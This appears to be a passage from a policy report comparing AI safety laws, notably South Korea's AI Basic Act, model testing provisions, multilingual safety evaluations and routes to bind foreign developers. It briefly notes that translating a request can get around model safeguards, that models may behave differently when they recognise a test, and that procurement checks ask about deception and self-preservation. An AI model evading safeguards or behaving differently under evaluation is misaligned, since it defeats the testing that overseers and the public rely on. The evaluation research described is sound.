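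Article 55 of the EU AI Act is short and easy to translate, but without the Code of Practice it leaves open which risks a developer has to look for. A government that copies the article needs to add its own list of risks, or at least refer to the European one.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea is the only other place in the sample with binding, economy-wide duties that reach model developers. Its law, passed in December 2024, is usually called the AI Basic Act or the AI Framework Act. The government put such a law on its agenda in 2019. A first consolidated bill lapsed at the end of the 2020–2024 parliament after civil-society groups and the national human rights commission objected to it. The next parliament merged nineteen bills into one within months. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, quotes the chair of the legislation committee as saying that parliament should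 pass the bill first and amend any unfinished parts later. The Act took full effect on 22 January 2026.

Article 32 is the part that bears on biological weapons. In Park's translation, it applies to an AI system whose training compute reaches a level set by decree. The company must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle, and set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents. It must submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, who decides how companies must carry out these duties. Park describes the article as in line with the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and partly inspired by a Californian bill that the state's governor vetoed. If that is right, a non-binding summit text contributed to a statute, but so did a bill from a state that has frontier labs.

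The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds two conditions. The system must use state-of-the-art AI technology, and it must pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The US International Trade Administration lists the same criteria in its guidance for American exporters. The extra conditions exclude large but harmless systems, but a developer could also use them to argue that last year's model is exempt because its technology is no longer state-of-the-art, even though it can still provide as much information about pathogens as it did at release.

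No Korean model reached the threshold when Park wrote in early 2026. He expected Article 32 to cover only a few American models, such as the latest versions of GPT and Grok. More models have probably crossed the threshold since, given how quickly the largest training runs have grown. A threshold this high exempts Korean developers, but it also leaves Article 32 without effect unless American companies cooperate.

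The Act therefore requires some foreign companies to appoint a representative in South Korea. The duty applies to a company without an address there if it meets any one of four conditions:

- total annual turnover of at least 1 trillion won;
- AI-related turnover of at least 10 billion won;
- an average of at least a million users in South Korea in the last quarter of the year;
- a previous fine under the Act.

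A frontier developer with a popular chatbot would probably meet more than one.

Most of the Act is about other things. Companies must tell users in advance when a product runs on generative or "high-impact" AI, and must label what generative AI produces. High-impact AI means systems that are used in a listed area and could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten such areas, including drinking water, medical devices, hiring, loans and school assessment, and the government can add more by decree. Companies that supply high-impact systems need a plan for managing risks, a way to explain results, human oversight, measures to protect users, and records of what they did. They must also "endeavor" to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Unlike the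 EU, South Korea bans no AI practices under this law.

A chatbot that helps somebody grow a pathogen is not high-impact AI in this sense, because weapons are not on the list. Unless the government adds a new area, Article 32 is the only part of the Act that could cover the biological finding. The Stimson Center points out that some systems could fall under both sets of duties. A frontier model inside a medical device might be one.

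The ministry narrowed the Act further when it wrote the detailed rules. Under its guideline, a system used in a listed area generally counts as high-impact only if it works without human intervention, and the ministry said that few uses apart from highly automated cars currently qualify. It also classed firms that merely use AI in their own business as "users", whom the law protects and who have no duties. Park gives the example of a company that screens job applicants with purchased software. The company would owe duties to the applicants under European law, but under the Korean rules the software's developer and reseller owe duties to the company, and the applicants get little protection. Park isn't neutral, because he chaired the subcommittee whose draft became a prototype for the government's plan to amend the Act. But civil-society groups with very different aims also objected. In a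 statement the day after the Act took effect, they said it neglects citizens' safety and human rights.

Breaches can lead to a corrective order, a suspension order or a fine of up to 30 million won, about US$20,000. But for the first year, the ministry has suspended fines and limited investigations to serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses. The limit on investigations may matter more than the suspension of fines, because without investigations the ministry has little means of checking whether a developer has understated its training compute or left something out of its report.

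In the first year of South Korea's AI Framework Act, the government has mostly drafted more rules. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* summarises a draft notice on how companies should identify, assess and mitigate risks under Article 32 and manage incidents. In May 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*, the science ministry proposed amending the Act's enforcement decree so that, from July, it would also count groups such as agricultural workers as vulnerable to AI. The presidential council on AI strategy has also called for amendments to the Act itself, partly to clarify who owes duties to whom.

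Before the Act took effect, critics attacked it from opposite sides. Min called the law toothless in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a response to the draft decree. ITIF, a Washington think tank, objected in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) to the Act's "blunt" compute threshold and to its "process-heavy reporting", preferring oversight of how systems perform. Both complaints can be right, because a company can spend a good deal of time on an Article 32 report without anyone learning whether its model would help a novice make a weapon.

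### Who has to assess the risk, and who sees the answer

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have some provision on assessing large-scale AI risks, but only Korea (five provisions), Brazil (three), the EU (one) and Australia (one) have any in binding law. Of all the provisions, 46 per cent put the duty on a public authority rather than a company. None of these authority-led assessments is tied to the stage before release, so the state watches models that are already on the market. This is some use against fraud, which a government can observe and respond to as it spreads, but much less against a biological weapon, where the first serious case could be a disaster.

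The result of an assessment also has to reach someone who can act on it. According to Schwab and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of the provisions require the assessor to share it with a named authority, and 65 per cent expressly do not. Korea does better than most on this point, since an Article 32 report goes to a minister who can issue orders.

Korea does worse on what the report must cover. The Act names no catastrophic risks, and Schwab and colleagues classify its assessment provisions under general risks and areas such as critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability. A developer could submit a report that covers invented answers and service failures but omits pathogens, and argue that it was complete. A guideline could close this gap, and the ministry assigned the Korean AI Safety Institute to write one on safety. However, a company could dispute a guideline more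 easily than a requirement in the statute.

This omission is common. Across the sample, 11 risk-assessment provisions name chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while 21 name fundamental rights and 21 name cyber risks. Six of the 11 apply before release, five of them in EU instruments and one in Singapore's voluntary AI Verify framework. Taiwan instead requires sectoral authorities to classify risks across 15 domains, including these weapons.

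Schwab and colleagues think the usual wording on rights and general harm comes from data protection law. That seems plausible, since officials who draft AI rules often have more experience with personal data than with microbiology. Because of that wording, many governments that received the biological finding have assessment rules that omit it.

### Whether any country outside the EU requires a test

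Assessing a risk and testing a model are different duties. A company can assess a risk by having its engineers discuss it, or by reading what other companies have found. To test a model, it must give the model tasks, or give people access to it, and measure what happens.

Schwab and colleagues count 136 provisions on evaluating models or verifying claims about them, and only six are in binding law. Their paper contradicts itself on the most important of these, the evaluation duties on model developers. According to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty in binding law. But the section on evaluation lists two binding provisions that apply to the company that built the model, Article 55(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's.

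The abstract appears to be right. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text of the Korean statute (2026), Article 30 is headed "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", while Articles 31 and 32 are each headed "Obligation". A heading can't settle what every paragraph in an article does, but Digital Policy Alert's summary of the law, *Bill on Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust-Based Foundations*, also says the government may promote verification and certification that organisations undertake voluntarily. Article 30 therefore appears to support these checks without requiring them.

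Schwab and colleagues say four of the six binding provisions impose some kind of evaluation on somebody. Without Article 30, the corrected count is three, and only one of those, a European provision, applies to a developer. Under the other two, the EU's AI Office checks certain AI systems itself, and Brazilian courts must arrange audits of their own AI.

Article 32 of the Korean statute requires developers to assess and mitigate the risks of frontier models, but it isn't a binding duty to test because it leaves the choice of method to the ministry and the company. Still, a developer can hardly identify and mitigate those risks without testing the model, and the minister could use the power to set methods to require particular tests. In October 2025 the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry not to make external certification or verification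 mandatory.

Most of the other 130 provisions are in guidance, strategies or unpassed bills. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would make some evaluation mandatory if passed. Of the 136 provisions, 90 allow or require self-assessment, and 30 allow for an independent evaluator. Slightly more provisions apply to deployers (43) than to providers (40). Another 23 set up institutes, testing programmes or toolkits without requiring anyone to undergo an evaluation.

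The World Internet Conference report found a similar pattern with a different method. It compared 24 countries on 22 indicators and judged that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in evaluation and verification. The report warns against reading the results as a ranking, and the two samples probably overlap. Even so, the similar findings make it less likely that the pattern comes from how Schwab and colleagues sorted their provisions.

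The biological finding calls for a human uplift test, which measures how much more people can do with a model than without it. A virology quiz can't show this, because a model may recite facts that anyone can find in a textbook. In a simple version of an uplift test, researchers might give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless task that needs similar skills.

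Two of the 136 provisions mention uplift testing, one in the EU's Code of Practice and the other in the UK AI Security Institute's description of its evaluations. The Code applies only to companies that sign it, and the institute tests only models that companies choose to submit. No binding provision in the sample mentions uplift testing, although it is the test that best fits the finding. Safety testing in general is the most common requirement, appearing in 21 provisions, but a company could satisfy most of them without asking a model any questions about biology.

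### What counts as failing

Schwab and colleagues found that the great majority of provisions that name a test do not specify a benchmark, a threshold or what counts as failing. A company that ran the test, got an alarming result and released the model anyway would have complied with such a provision.

The biological finding shows why drafters avoid the question. The developers' tests in 2025 left open whether their models would help a novice. Under a rule that a model fails only if tests show a significant increase in what novices can do, those models would probably have passed, and their developers could have released them without extra safeguards. Under a rule that a model fails unless tests show no such increase, the same results would have counted as a failure. The two rules differ only in whether the public or the company bears the burden of uncertainty.

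The first version would be reasonable for most products, because regulators can withdraw a faulty appliance and compensate its owners. The second fits biological weapons better, because the harm could be very large and irreversible, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. However, it may require developers to restrict harmless models. A drafter can reduce that burden by letting a company release a model that fails, provided the company first adds safeguards that independent testers cannot get around. Several developers did something close to this voluntarily in 2025, but they judged their own safeguards.

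A drafter also has to decide where to set the pass mark. A number in a statute goes out of date quickly, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Park advises other countries to get flexibility from international industry standards and keep the legal duties clear. This advice is premature for general-purpose models, because the EU still has no harmonised standard to refer to. In the meantime, a statute can require a failure condition, name the authority that sets it, and leave the number to a notice that the authority can revise. South Korea's Article 32 already gives the minister most of that power, but it does not require the minister to set a pass mark.

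### What a failed test leads to

A pass mark has little effect unless somebody can act when a model falls short of it. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most other countries with an institute that tests models have not given it the power to act on the results.

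South Korea's law gives the ministry enforcement powers, but the fines are small. A foreign company with exactly 1 trillion won in turnover, the level at which it needs a local representative, would face a maximum fine of 0.003 per cent of that turnover. The European maximum for the same company would be about a thousand times higher. Frontier developers can treat a fine of US$20,000 as a minor expense, so the Korean law depends on the ministry's power to order a correction or a suspension. A suspension would hurt a developer with many Korean users, but it would also cut those users off from the developer's model, and as of early 2026 no Korean company had trained one on the same scale.

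## Fitting safety rules to local languages, harms and uses

A model's training compute is the same in Seoul as in Nairobi, so one country can copy another's compute threshold unchanged. Other parts of a safety rule work less well when copied. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Swahili, and a bias test written for American users may leave out the prejudice that matters most in India. Governments and campaigners therefore ask for rules suited to the local context, but they can mean several different things by that.

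### What local fit can mean

Language is the most obvious thing to adapt. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian civil-society organisation, brought together native Hindi speakers, including social workers and journalists, to rework two existing safety benchmarks. They produced about a thousand prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes, according to *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's policy brief for Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include technology companies and civil-society groups. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that 47 of 135 countries have a framework that addresses cultural and linguistic diversity, but few of these countries legally oblige developers to train on diverse data or adapt their systems.

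A test can also be in the right language but measure the wrong harm. BBQ, an American test of bias in question answering, covers nine kinds of bias, including race, religion and age, but not caste. Indian evaluators had to adapt it before they could run it on a model. They checked its question templates by hand and had annotators judge whether each one made sense in India. They then machine-translated the templates into seven Indian languages, had people correct the translations, and devised new ways of scoring.

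How reliable an AI system needs to be depends on where people use it. In 2025, Singapore paired 17 organisations that deploy AI with 16 specialist testers. One lesson was that an error rate acceptable in a customer-service chatbot may be far too high in a clinic.

Legal institutions also differ. In its guidance on generative AI, New Zealand tells public service agencies to consult iwi, or Māori tribes, and to respect Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should control data about themselves. Few other countries could copy this approach. The Cayman Islands, with 89,000 people, has no AI regulator and does not plan to create one. Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI part of the Cayman Islands' digital strategy, explains in *When the framework doesn't fit* that the territory wants its financial regulator and ombudsman to take on the work.

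Finally, countries have different priorities. Vietnam requires new data centres to draw less than 1.4 units of electricity in total for each unit their computers use. A country with plentiful cheap power might not set such a limit.

A government deciding whether to rely on a foreign test result should look mainly at language, harms and setting. Its institutions and priorities affect who enforces a rule and which problem it tackles first, but they don't change how a model behaves.

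### Whether safeguards hold outside English

Researchers had evidence of safety gaps between languages before governments jointly tested for them. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) describes XSafety, a ten-language benchmark on which widely used models of the time were significantly less safe in other languages than in English. A simple prompt change could cut ChatGPT's unsafe answers to non-English questions by 42 per cent, which suggests that the model had learned some restraint but did not apply it reliably.

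*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a 2025 joint test by evaluation bodies and other government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The test covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts dealt with privacy breaches, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. According to Dias, the participants concluded that safeguards lag in languages other than English and that automated translation of the datasets is not enough.

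Someone has to decide whether each answer is harmful. Evaluators often give this job to a second language model, called a judge, because people would take too long to read every answer. But the judge may also be worse in Swahili than in English. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 5 per cent of English prompts and 10 per cent of Swahili ones. If the judge spots 95 per cent of the unsafe answers in English but only 60 per cent in Swahili, and raises no false alarms, the results will be:

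English: 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75 per cent

Swahili: 0.10 × 0.60 = 6 per cent

The measured gap is 1.25 percentage points when the real gap is 5, so a ministry reading the results might think the chatbot is nearly as safe in Swahili. For this reason, the joint exercise used human annotators as well as a judge model. Its participants advise evaluators to try different judge models, and different wordings and languages for the judge's instructions, to see whether the verdicts change.

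Singapore's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, whose report came out in 2025, relied more on human ingenuity for its red teaming, or adversarial testing. It covered ten Asia-Pacific languages and nine countries, and the organisers drew up a list of cultural biases for the region. Adams and colleagues report that safeguards were weaker in the regional languages than in English, and that participants found more successful exploits in them. The number of exploits depends partly on how long people spent on each language, so this is better evidence that a gap exists than of its size.

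A later joint exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the participants translated English test sets into eight other languages and had native speakers check them. Singapore ran the main tests, while France and South Korea tried their own variations. This time the participants used two judges and also translated the agents' instructions, to see whether their language affected the results. An agent's mistakes can be more serious than a chatbot's, because an agent that misreads a request may send money or data to the wrong person.

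XSafety, the first joint exercise and Singapore's challenge used different methods and all found weaker safeguards outside English, so the general finding is fairly secure. But developers have since released new models, and the gap may have narrowed or moved to other languages. A government should therefore test the version it intends to use.

The gap is also a problem for people who speak only English. Bengio and colleagues found that users can sometimes defeat safeguards by rephrasing a request, and translation is an easy way to rephrase one. Someone in London who wants help with a cyberattack could translate the request into Telugu and the answer back into English. Richer countries therefore have a selfish reason to help pay for tests in Telugu.

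### Frontier risks and the systems already in use

In poorer countries, the most consequential AI decisions about people often come from systems other than frontier models, such as a scoring system that a welfare ministry or hospital uses for one purpose. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue that the new safety institutes will leave such systems unexamined, because governments designed the institutes to study frontier models and risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They found fewer than twenty published independent evaluations from the past ten years of systems in use in Latin America, the Caribbean, Africa, and South and Southeast Asia combined. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms.

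The paper's most striking case is a child-welfare system in an unnamed Latin American country. Eticas, the auditing organisation that published the paper, delivered its audit of the system in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never released the report. The system uses data about 3.9 million children to predict which of them are at risk. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 on a common measure of accuracy. This means that the model, when comparing a child whom the authorities later separated from their family with one whom they did not, gives the first child the higher risk score 94 per cent of the time.

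Caseworkers see only the children who trigger an alert. The model flags the riskiest 5 per cent of children, and at that threshold it caught 73 per cent of those who were later separated. If it scored all 3.9 million children in the data, it would flag 195,000. About 3 in 1,000 children are later separated, or 11,700 of the 3.9 million, and the model would find roughly 8,500 of them and miss 3,200. Only about one flagged child in 23 would therefore be among those later separated. The system ran in pilot municipalities, so the real numbers were smaller, but the proportions should be similar.

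The auditors also found that the developers had chosen to predict separation because the model could predict it best, although many children suffer serious violations of their rights and stay with their families. The developers had also left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the training data, but the system scored them every month. Testing a frontier model would not have revealed these faults.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard have an interest in their conclusion, since Eticas carries out audits and Galdon Clavell is president of an association of auditors. They also overstate how narrow the institutes' work is. The first joint exercise tested for privacy breaches and ordinary crime in languages such as Swahili and Telugu. And they cite the *International AI Safety Report* as the institutes' own output, but it is the independent review that Bengio chairs, so its focus on frontier risks is weak evidence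 about what the institutes are for. Still, they seem to be right on their central point, that testing whether a model leaks private data in Swahili is very different from checking whom a ministry's system has harmed.

In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, a Brookings commentary, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) make the case for safety work in poorer countries, arguing that states with few resources suffer most when important systems fail. They report that a 2022 ransomware attack hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost the country about 2.4 per cent of its annual GDP. More capable models could make such attacks more frequent. The three also argue that safety encourages people to adopt a technology, citing M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile-money service that people trusted partly because it was secure.

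Not all their figures are reliable. They put the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021 at 10 per cent of GDP, "or $4.12 billion", but the continent's GDP is in the trillions, so that sum would be well under 1 per cent. The Costa Rican attack is better evidence, though it shows only how vulnerable a small state can be, not how much AI adds to the danger.

Wiaterek and colleagues count bias and job disruption as safety problems, and they warn that generic global frameworks often miss local weaknesses. A government with little money should spend most of its domestic testing budget on deployed systems. It can use another country's published results on whether a model contains the knowledge needed to make a weapon, because that knowledge is the same wherever the model is used. But nobody abroad is likely to audit an AI system used in its child-welfare services unless somebody pays them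 to. Cyber defence is worth paying for in any case, because attackers can use frontier models without the government's permission.

### What to test, how, and who can do it

Dias gives governments some advice on how to choose, based partly on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. She uses "AI assurance" to mean assessing whether a system is trustworthy and telling others the result.

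She suggests starting with a national risk assessment that involves affected communities and local experts as well as engineers. The results will vary, since criminal groups that use AI for scams are a leading concern in Southeast Asia, while Pacific island states worry more about environmental effects and control over Indigenous data. The government then lists the qualities it wants to check, with human rights as the minimum. Open-weight models need separate treatment because users can modify them after release.

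A country can examine what an AI system does or how an organisation manages it. Dias recommends doing both where possible, and testing whole systems as well as models. A local company may take a foreign model and add its own instructions, documents and filters, none of which the original developer tested. If testing a system's behaviour is too difficult, Dias says, a country can put organisational practices and professional expertise first.

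This fallback is risky because a company can have excellent procedures and a bad chatbot. Meyer and Rowan expected this sort of gap wherever outsiders can't easily judge the output. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, certifies an organisation's processes and documents but not the behaviour of its systems. A certificate is useful for finding out whom to contact when something goes wrong, but a ministry shouldn't accept it in place of even a small test of the system.

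Many of Dias's interviewees saw a lack of computing power as a major obstacle. Testing also needs reliable internet and people with unusual combinations of skills, some of whom leave for better pay abroad. Stanford University's HELM, a large evaluation of 30 models, cost US$38,001 in access fees for the closed models and used about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. India's initial budget for AI trust and safety was roughly US$2 million, compared with US$65 million for the UK's institute in 2025.

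But a ministry buying one chatbot does not need to compare 30 models. It can use free software such as the British institute's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, and spend most of its money on people who know the language and the work. For a test of that size, staff time is probably a bigger obstacle than computing power.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard go further and argue that the main shortage is of funding, because people acquire the skills once somebody pays for evaluations. Their evidence includes thirteen assessments that Eticas carried out with a German development programme in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The systems assessed ranged from one that warns of landslides in Rwanda to one that estimates coffee yields in Uganda. The assessors found significant risks in every system, and some of the remedies were cheap, such as making Ugandan farmers' records anonymous before publishing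 them.

This shows that an experienced outside team can do the work on a modest budget. But Eticas had several hundred audits and assessments to learn from, and a new ministry unit would be slower and make more mistakes. Eticas has published its method, which should help. Even so, funding probably has to come before training, since few people will train for jobs that aren't funded.

### A health ministry and a foreign chatbot

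Suppose that a health ministry in East Africa wants to offer patients an American company's chatbot in Swahili and English. It would answer questions about symptoms and tell people when to go to a clinic. The company hands over a long file of test results, nearly all from tests in English. The ministry might sort the issues like this:

| Issue | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model know how to make biological weapons? | Accept foreign results | Its knowledge does not depend on the country |
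| Are the company's servers secure? | Accept, if an independent assessor checked the servers that will hold the ministry's data | The same security protects customers in every country |
| Does the chatbot refuse harmful requests? | Retest | Safeguards may be weaker in Swahili |
| Does it recognise urgent symptoms? | Retest | Common diseases differ, and so do patients' descriptions of them |
| Does it work equally well for women and men of all ages? | Retest | Foreign test users may not resemble local patients |
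| Who must correct bad advice? | Write a rule | A test cannot assign responsibility |
| What happens when the company updates the model? | Write a rule | Old results may not apply to the new version |

If a foreign institute found that the model lacks the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, the ministry can rely on that result. If the institute found that the model has the knowledge but refuses to share it, the ministry has to check that the model also refuses in Swahili.

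To test for urgent symptoms, nurses could write 300 messages of the kind that patients send, some mixing Swahili and English, and doctors could confirm that each one describes an emergency. Invented messages also avoid most of the legal difficulties of using patients' data. Suppose the chatbot sends all 300 imaginary patients to a clinic. It might still fail sometimes. A statistical rule of thumb says that if a test finds no failures in *n* cases, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*:

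3 ÷ 300 = 1 per cent

If 2,000 people with urgent symptoms used the chatbot each month, a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean 20 missed emergencies a month. The ministry would need 3,000 messages without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent. Whether that is worth the effort depends partly on what patients would do without the chatbot. The standard should be higher if they would otherwise speak to a nurse by phone than if they would get no advice.

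A good overall result can also hide a bad one for a particular group. Robot Laura, a system used in Brazilian hospitals, warns staff when a patient may be getting worse. Eticas examined 2,874 records from one hospital and found that, among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's warnings were right for 67.9 per cent of the men it flagged but only 39.3 per cent of the women. It was also more likely to miss women of that age who did get worse. If only 30 of the ministry's 300 messages came from young women, a system could pass all 30 and still have a true failure rate of up to 10 per cent for them. The ministry should therefore write extra messages for the groups it is most worried about.

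Testing can't settle who is responsible for mistakes. When Eticas assessed a service that gives farming advice in Kenya and India, it asked who answers for errors and updates when one organisation supplies the data, another the model and a third the service. The health ministry can deal with much of this in its contract. The company could agree to give notice before it changes the model, let the ministry repeat its tests, and correct dangerous advice within a fixed time. Before anyone knows the test results, the parties should also agree to publish them, since the institutions that commissioned the child-welfare audit were free to keep it secret. The contract covers only this purchase, so if private clinics and pharmacies start to use similar chatbots, the ministry will need a regulation that applies to them too.

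### When local context becomes an excuse

A government can also appeal to local context to ask less of companies, or of itself. Deasey-Weinstein says of small countries, "We are not asking for a lower standard", and describes their aim as a different route to the same destination. This suggests checking whether a local change removes a protection without replacing it. India's caste test adds a protection. The Cayman plan changes who enforces the rules and would leave the protections intact if the existing regulators get the powers and skills they need. A ministry weakens the rule if it drops a testing requirement because its AI industry is young and puts nothing in its place.

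Governments may themselves misuse AI. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that governments in 35 of the 135 countries had used AI systems that pose unacceptable risks between November 2023 and September 2025. More than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places. The definition of unacceptable risk also covers social scoring, discriminatory public services and the use of AI in armed conflict.

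The figure does not show that countries which stress local context misuse AI more than others. The index's researchers deduct a percentage from a country's score according to how many kinds of misuse they documented there. The published scores imply that France, Germany and the UK each lost 7 per cent, which corresponds to two kinds. The Netherlands lost the maximum of 10 per cent, for four kinds, and still came fifth overall. Turkmenistan, one of the world's most closed countries, lost nothing. Journalists and courts can expose misuse much more easily in the Netherlands than in Turkmenistan, so 35 is probably too low, and the list is a poor guide to where misuse is worst.

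The objection is stronger for rules that leave out the state. Only 18 per cent of the countries require their governments to disclose the algorithmic systems they use. Amnesty International could not complete an audit of a government system in the Indian state of Telangana because it could not get access. In Buenos Aires, the law allowed the authorities to use facial recognition only to look for people on a list of fugitives. Two civil-society organisations brought a constitutional challenge, and court-ordered technical examinations showed that the system had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. The system was ruled unconstitutional in 2022.

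Argentina's own constitution and courts did more for those people than a foreign benchmark could have. A government that says its AI rules fit local conditions should let its own courts, auditors and campaigners inspect the systems it uses. If it exempts those systems, there is good reason to doubt that claim.

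## Which companies these countries can bind

A government can open its own AI systems to inspection whenever it chooses. It has less control over a developer in California that may have no office, staff or bank account in the country. But the ministries, banks, hospitals and websites that use the developer's model are within reach, and a duty placed on them can sometimes change what the developer does. There are five main routes:

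| Route | Who has the duty | What a government can demand | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | The developer, if it offers its model in the country | Risk assessments, tests, a local representative, changes to the model | The developer can leave, or ignore a fine if it has no assets there |
| Public procurement | Suppliers that want a government contract | Test results, notice of updates, a right to retest | Private customers |
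| Licences | Banks, hospitals and other licensed firms that use the model | Checks on suppliers, records, an end to the use of a product | Anyone without a licence |
| Platform liability | Services that carry content | Removal or labelling of unlawful or synthetic material | Harm that involves no published content |
| Blocking | Internet providers and app stores | An end to access | Users who get round the block, and downloaded copies of open-weight models |

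### From market access to blocking

Only a condition on market access puts a duty on the developer itself, whoever its customers are. Schwab and colleagues found such duties in force across the whole economy only in the EU and South Korea. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) points out that the EU has leverage because its market has 450 million consumers. A smaller country has to consider whether the developer would leave rather than comply.

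Suppose a developer earns US$500,000 a year in a country whose government requires a test costing US$1 million. The developer would probably withdraw. If ten such countries accepted the result of a single test, the developer would pay US$1 million to keep US$5 million a year, and would probably stay. It might still ignore a country's fine if it had no assets there to seize, which is one reason to require a local representative, as South Korea does.

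In procurement, the government is a customer and can refuse to buy. New South Wales, an Australian state, requires its agencies to use an assessment framework. Under it, they ask whether they can shut a system down without resistance, and whether the system shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. These questions are close to the concern about loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*. Schwab and colleagues found only four provisions in their sample on testing whether people can control a system, and three of them are in this framework. However, the agency answering the questions may know little about the model beyond what the supplier has told it.

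Governments can also use procurement to help their own industries. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes binding, reciprocal purchasing among middle powers, which would give their companies reliable first customers. That might create more suppliers, but it wouldn't by itself make any model safer. Schwab and colleagues found no purchasing rule in their sample that favours domestic suppliers.

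Licensing rules reach AI developers only indirectly, through the licensed companies that use their products. A supervisor can tell a bank to check its AI supplier, as the UAE's Central Bank does, and the bank then has to get the information from the developer. If the developer refuses, the bank can only buy from someone else. A large bank may get what it asks for, but a clinic with a single subscription has little chance. The developer has no legal duty to either unless a contract creates one.

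Under India's 2026 rules, an online service that fails to act on unlawful material loses its safe harbour, the rule that shields it from liability for what its users post. The rules also shorten the deadlines for taking material down. In Brazil, a 2026 resolution of the electoral court places duties on those who distribute synthetic campaign material. Neither the Indian rules nor the Brazilian resolution places a duty on the company whose model made the material.

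A developer that runs its own chatbot may still come under these rules. Australia's 2024 online safety standard applies to suppliers of internet services, so it could cover the developer as a website operator, but not as a model builder. Rules about published content also do little when the harm comes from a private conversation, such as one about growing a pathogen.

A government can block a service without the developer's cooperation by ordering internet providers and app stores to cut it off. But the order cuts off hospitals along with criminals, and the criminals may be better at getting round it, for instance with software that makes their connection appear to come from abroad. A block also can't remove an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and it gives the regulator no information about the model. Blocking is probably most useful as a threat to back up a smaller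 demand, and the threat gets weaker as more of the country's businesses come to depend on the service.

### Speed and force at the price of reach

Many governments have worked through existing regulators instead of regulating the developers. Of the 101 instruments that Schwab and colleagues examined, 25 govern a single sector. These contain 97 of the 382 provisions, about a quarter. Finance has the most provisions, with 21, followed by digital services with 17, criminal law with 12, elections with 11 and health with eight. Half of the 20 jurisdictions have no sectoral instrument.

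The 21 financial provisions come from five documents, none of them a statute. Schwab and colleagues still classify 15 of the provisions as enforceable soft law, meaning recommendations from a body with enforcement powers. Those 15 come from the UAE, South Korea, the UK and Israel. India's document contributes none because an advisory committee wrote it.

The legal basis varies. Israel's document comes from its anti-money-laundering authority, the Emirati one rests on consumer protection, and the British one concerns resilience to cyberattacks. In each case, the regulator already supervises the firms it is writing to. It keeps a register of them and is in regular contact with them, and a bank that ignores the guidance can expect questions about it. The regulator can also issue guidance without waiting for a parliament.

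In the figure of 15, "enforceable" means that the body that issued a recommendation has the power to enforce it, even if it hasn't used that power. South Korea's financial guidelines, for example, are voluntary, and nothing happens to a company that fails to report an incident under them. So 15 is better read as the most that supervisors could enforce.

The sectoral rules hardly cover general-purpose models. Of the 97 provisions, 25 apply to providers, and only four of those require or recommend evaluating the model. Three are Singaporean and one is British, and Schwab and colleagues classify all four as unenforceable. Every enforceable sectoral provision applies to a system already running inside a supervised organisation. A supervisor can therefore require a bank to check its chatbot, but these rules give no one the power to make the developer check the underlying model.

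This route is quick because the supervisor already has power over the firm, but its reach is narrow, since that power does not extend to the developer.

A borrowed reporting rule also keeps its original trigger, which was designed for other kinds of incident. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives a customer useful advice on making a nerve agent. The bank may have nothing it must report, because no suspicious payment has taken place, no personal data has leaked and the service has not gone down. Regulators can adapt the trigger to some extent. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to report suspicions arising from the use of generative AI or deepfakes, whether in their own dealings or in a customer's behaviour. That should help it find AI-assisted fraud, but the chatbot's advice on nerve agents would still fall outside its remit.

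A law that applies across sectors can bind more companies. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, bans some commercial uses of AI unless the firm meets certain conditions. These bans, in the zone's 2023 data protection regulations, are the only binding provisions that Schwab and colleagues found in the UAE. Using an existing power to accredit certifiers, the zone's data protection commissioner added a scheme in 2026 in which outside bodies certify that systems meet the conditions. The rules apply to banks and other firms alike, but only within the zone.

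### Whether European rules change models used elsewhere

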